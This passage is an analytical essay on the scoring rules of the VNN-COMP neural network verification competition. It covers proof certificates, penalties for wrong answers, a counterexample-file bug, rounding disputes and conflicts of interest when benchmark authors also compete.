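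A compact certificate stores only the tree of splits. A tree with a million final branches has 999,999 splits, and two bytes are enough to name the neuron at each, so the file takes about 2 megabytes. The checker then has to prove each branch again, which would take nearly three hours at a hundredth of a second per branch. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who include NeuralSAT's developers, uses trees of neuron states so that one checker can check proofs from several verifiers.

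Verifiers that simplify a network before analysing it need an additional proof. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues require one proof that the simplified network satisfies the property and another that this result also holds for the original network.

These methods suit ReLU networks best, because a ReLU has just two linear pieces. For tanh or the softmax in a transformer, the checker would also need bounds proved correct. Requiring certificates today would therefore exclude many unsat answers on the vision transformers, where the evidence for soundness is weakest.

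Cost also limits how many proofs the organisers can check. The time limits in the 2026 regular track add up to 132 hours per tool, and Ladner and colleagues already describe the cost of running so many tools on rented computers as high. If checking a proof took as long as finding it, the time for unsat answers would double. The organisers could check a random sample instead, but they would then need a larger penalty. If they checked one answer in ten, the penalty for an invalid answer would have to be 1,590 points to deter guessing as well as a full check with a penalty of 150 points.

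A failed check also doesn't prove that the answer is false, so a deduction of this size could punish a verifier whose answer is correct but whose proof writer is faulty. SV-COMP's rule is milder and easier to adopt gradually. It withholds the points for an unconfirmed answer, and only where a witness format exists. VNN-COMP could begin with ReLU networks and award, for example, 10 points for a certified unsat and 5 for an uncertified one. With a penalty of 150, guessing without a certificate would then gain points on average only if wd were below 5/155, or 3.2 percent.

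### When one bug causes hundreds of errors

The number of wrong answers a tool gives is a poor measure of how many faults it has. Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, far more than all the other tools combined, and the last-minute bug in its counterexample files probably caused nearly all of them.

The results mostly fit this explanation. On SafeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties, and other tools found counterexamples for 662 queries. But if α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, the bug can't explain every penalty. Agate received 18 penalties on a set of 21 queries about image generators, 15 on the power-grid queries and one on NN4Sys. α,β-CROWN proved all but 13 of the properties in the first set, all but 7 in the second and all of them in the third, so at least 5, 8 and 1 of these penalties, or 14 in total, were for properties that hold. The other 941 penalties could all be for correct sat answers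 with unusable files.

This bug would have given Agate a large negative score, but because of the floor its overall score was 0. If the organisers had treated all 955 answers as unknown, its 254 accepted proofs would have earned about 80 points, far below the 450.8 of the tool in twelfth place.

SV-COMP reduces such accidents with a training phase. The organisers run each tool on the relevant tasks and send the results to the teams, which can then correct and resubmit their tools. VNN-COMP also returns result files to participants, and in 2026 its organisers published their evaluation platform so that teams can run it on their own servers. A compulsory trial run that validates every counterexample would probably have caught Agate's bug.

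### When rounding looks like unsoundness

A heavy penalty is also unfair if the error is in the last digits of a number. The 2026 rules allow for rounding in a network's outputs but not in its inputs, so a counterexample that rounding has pushed just outside the input region can incur a 150-point penalty.

NeuralSAT may have lost a place this way. The reports list the same version of its code for 2025 and 2026. On SafeNLP it had no penalties in either scoring of 2025, but 86 in 2026. Its accepted sat answers fell from 645 to 573. Those 573 answers and the 86 penalties add up to 659, close to the 662 queries with known counterexamples. The exact check of the input region most likely rejected many of its counterexamples, although some of the penalties could be for false unsat answers.

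These 86 penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score on the benchmark to 0. If the penalised results had counted as unknown, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and 1814.7 overall. That would have put it above PyRAT, which scored 1813.6, and in third place instead of fourth.

Organisers could settle many of these cases by rerunning the network in higher precision. A more reliable method is to compute rigorous bounds on the rounding error at the reported input, which give an interval that contains the exact output. The counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic if the whole interval violates the property, and invalid if the whole interval satisfies it. The case stays open only if the interval includes both outputs that violate the property and outputs that satisfy it. The calculation covers a single input, so it takes far less time than verification, and it would replace the fixed tolerance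 of 0.0001 with one that fits each network.

Some disputes would remain, because a counterexample can be valid for the deployed floating-point network but invalid in exact arithmetic. The organisers would have to specify whether verifiers should reason about the floating-point network or the exact one. If a claimed counterexample lies slightly outside the allowed input region, they could move it to the nearest allowed point, run the network again, and score the answer as unknown if the violation disappears.

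To show how open cases affect the ranking, organisers could add a third set of scores to the two in the 2025 report, leaving out every query on which the tools still disagree. Unsupported proofs that no tool contradicts would remain in that set, so they need separate treatment. For example, ACT's 200 unsat answers on the vision transformers lowered α,β-CROWN's score there from 100 to 61.5. Removing ACT from that benchmark would leave the order of the top four tools unchanged, and readers could see this if the report gave the scores with and without ACT.

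### Deterring new tools and new layers

Developers are most likely to make mistakes in new code, so a severe penalty most affects new tools and support for new layer types. A team that estimates a 10 percent chance of error in its first transformer proofs should answer "unknown" if every wrong answer will be caught. Neither the organisers nor the team then learn anything about the new code from the competition.

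The present penalty has not kept new tools away, since the number of ranked tools rose from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026. Disqualification might still deter them, because the floor and the low detection rate have limited how much tools lose for wrong answers.

SV-COMP gives untested areas a trial period. In 2025 it ran 673 tasks with a new Java property as a demonstration category, which did not count towards the overall score. VNN-COMP could do the same for a new layer type, publishing errors in the first year and penalising them from the second. It could also run, but not rank, tools that base their unsat answers on samples, as SV-COMP does with tools that no team actively supports. Their results would still help find counterexamples, but their estimates would not score points as proofs.

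### Benchmark authors who also compete

A competition that uses known answers or hidden queries has to decide who may know them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, including SoundnessBench, and members of other competing teams proposed at least six more. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also belong to a team that entered a tool.

α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 benchmarks from other sources and averaged 92 on its own seven, so the scores don't suggest that it gained from its own benchmarks. Without those seven, it would still have won, with 1700 points against Vibecheck's 1633. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the track was on SoundnessBench.

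Benchmark authors can have an advantage that these averages don't show, because they decide which queries to filter out and know which attacks their counterexamples evade. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, while NeuralSAT found 30 and CORA found none. This could be because α,β-CROWN had a better attack or because its team knew how they had hidden the counterexamples. Vibecheck, from another group, found 39 in 2026, so outsiders can find most of them too.

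Excluding competitors from writing benchmarks would remove much of the competition's material, including its main soundness test. A smaller change would be to have benchmark authors submit a program that generates the queries. After the deadline for tools, the organisers would run it with their own random seed and keep the planted answers secret. The authors would still know the method, but they could not tune their tool to individual queries. For SoundnessBench, somebody would have to train new networks and attack them thoroughly between the deadline and the evaluation. The attacks should preferably come from several teams, so that the counterexamples are hidden from the authors' own tool as well as from their rivals' tools.
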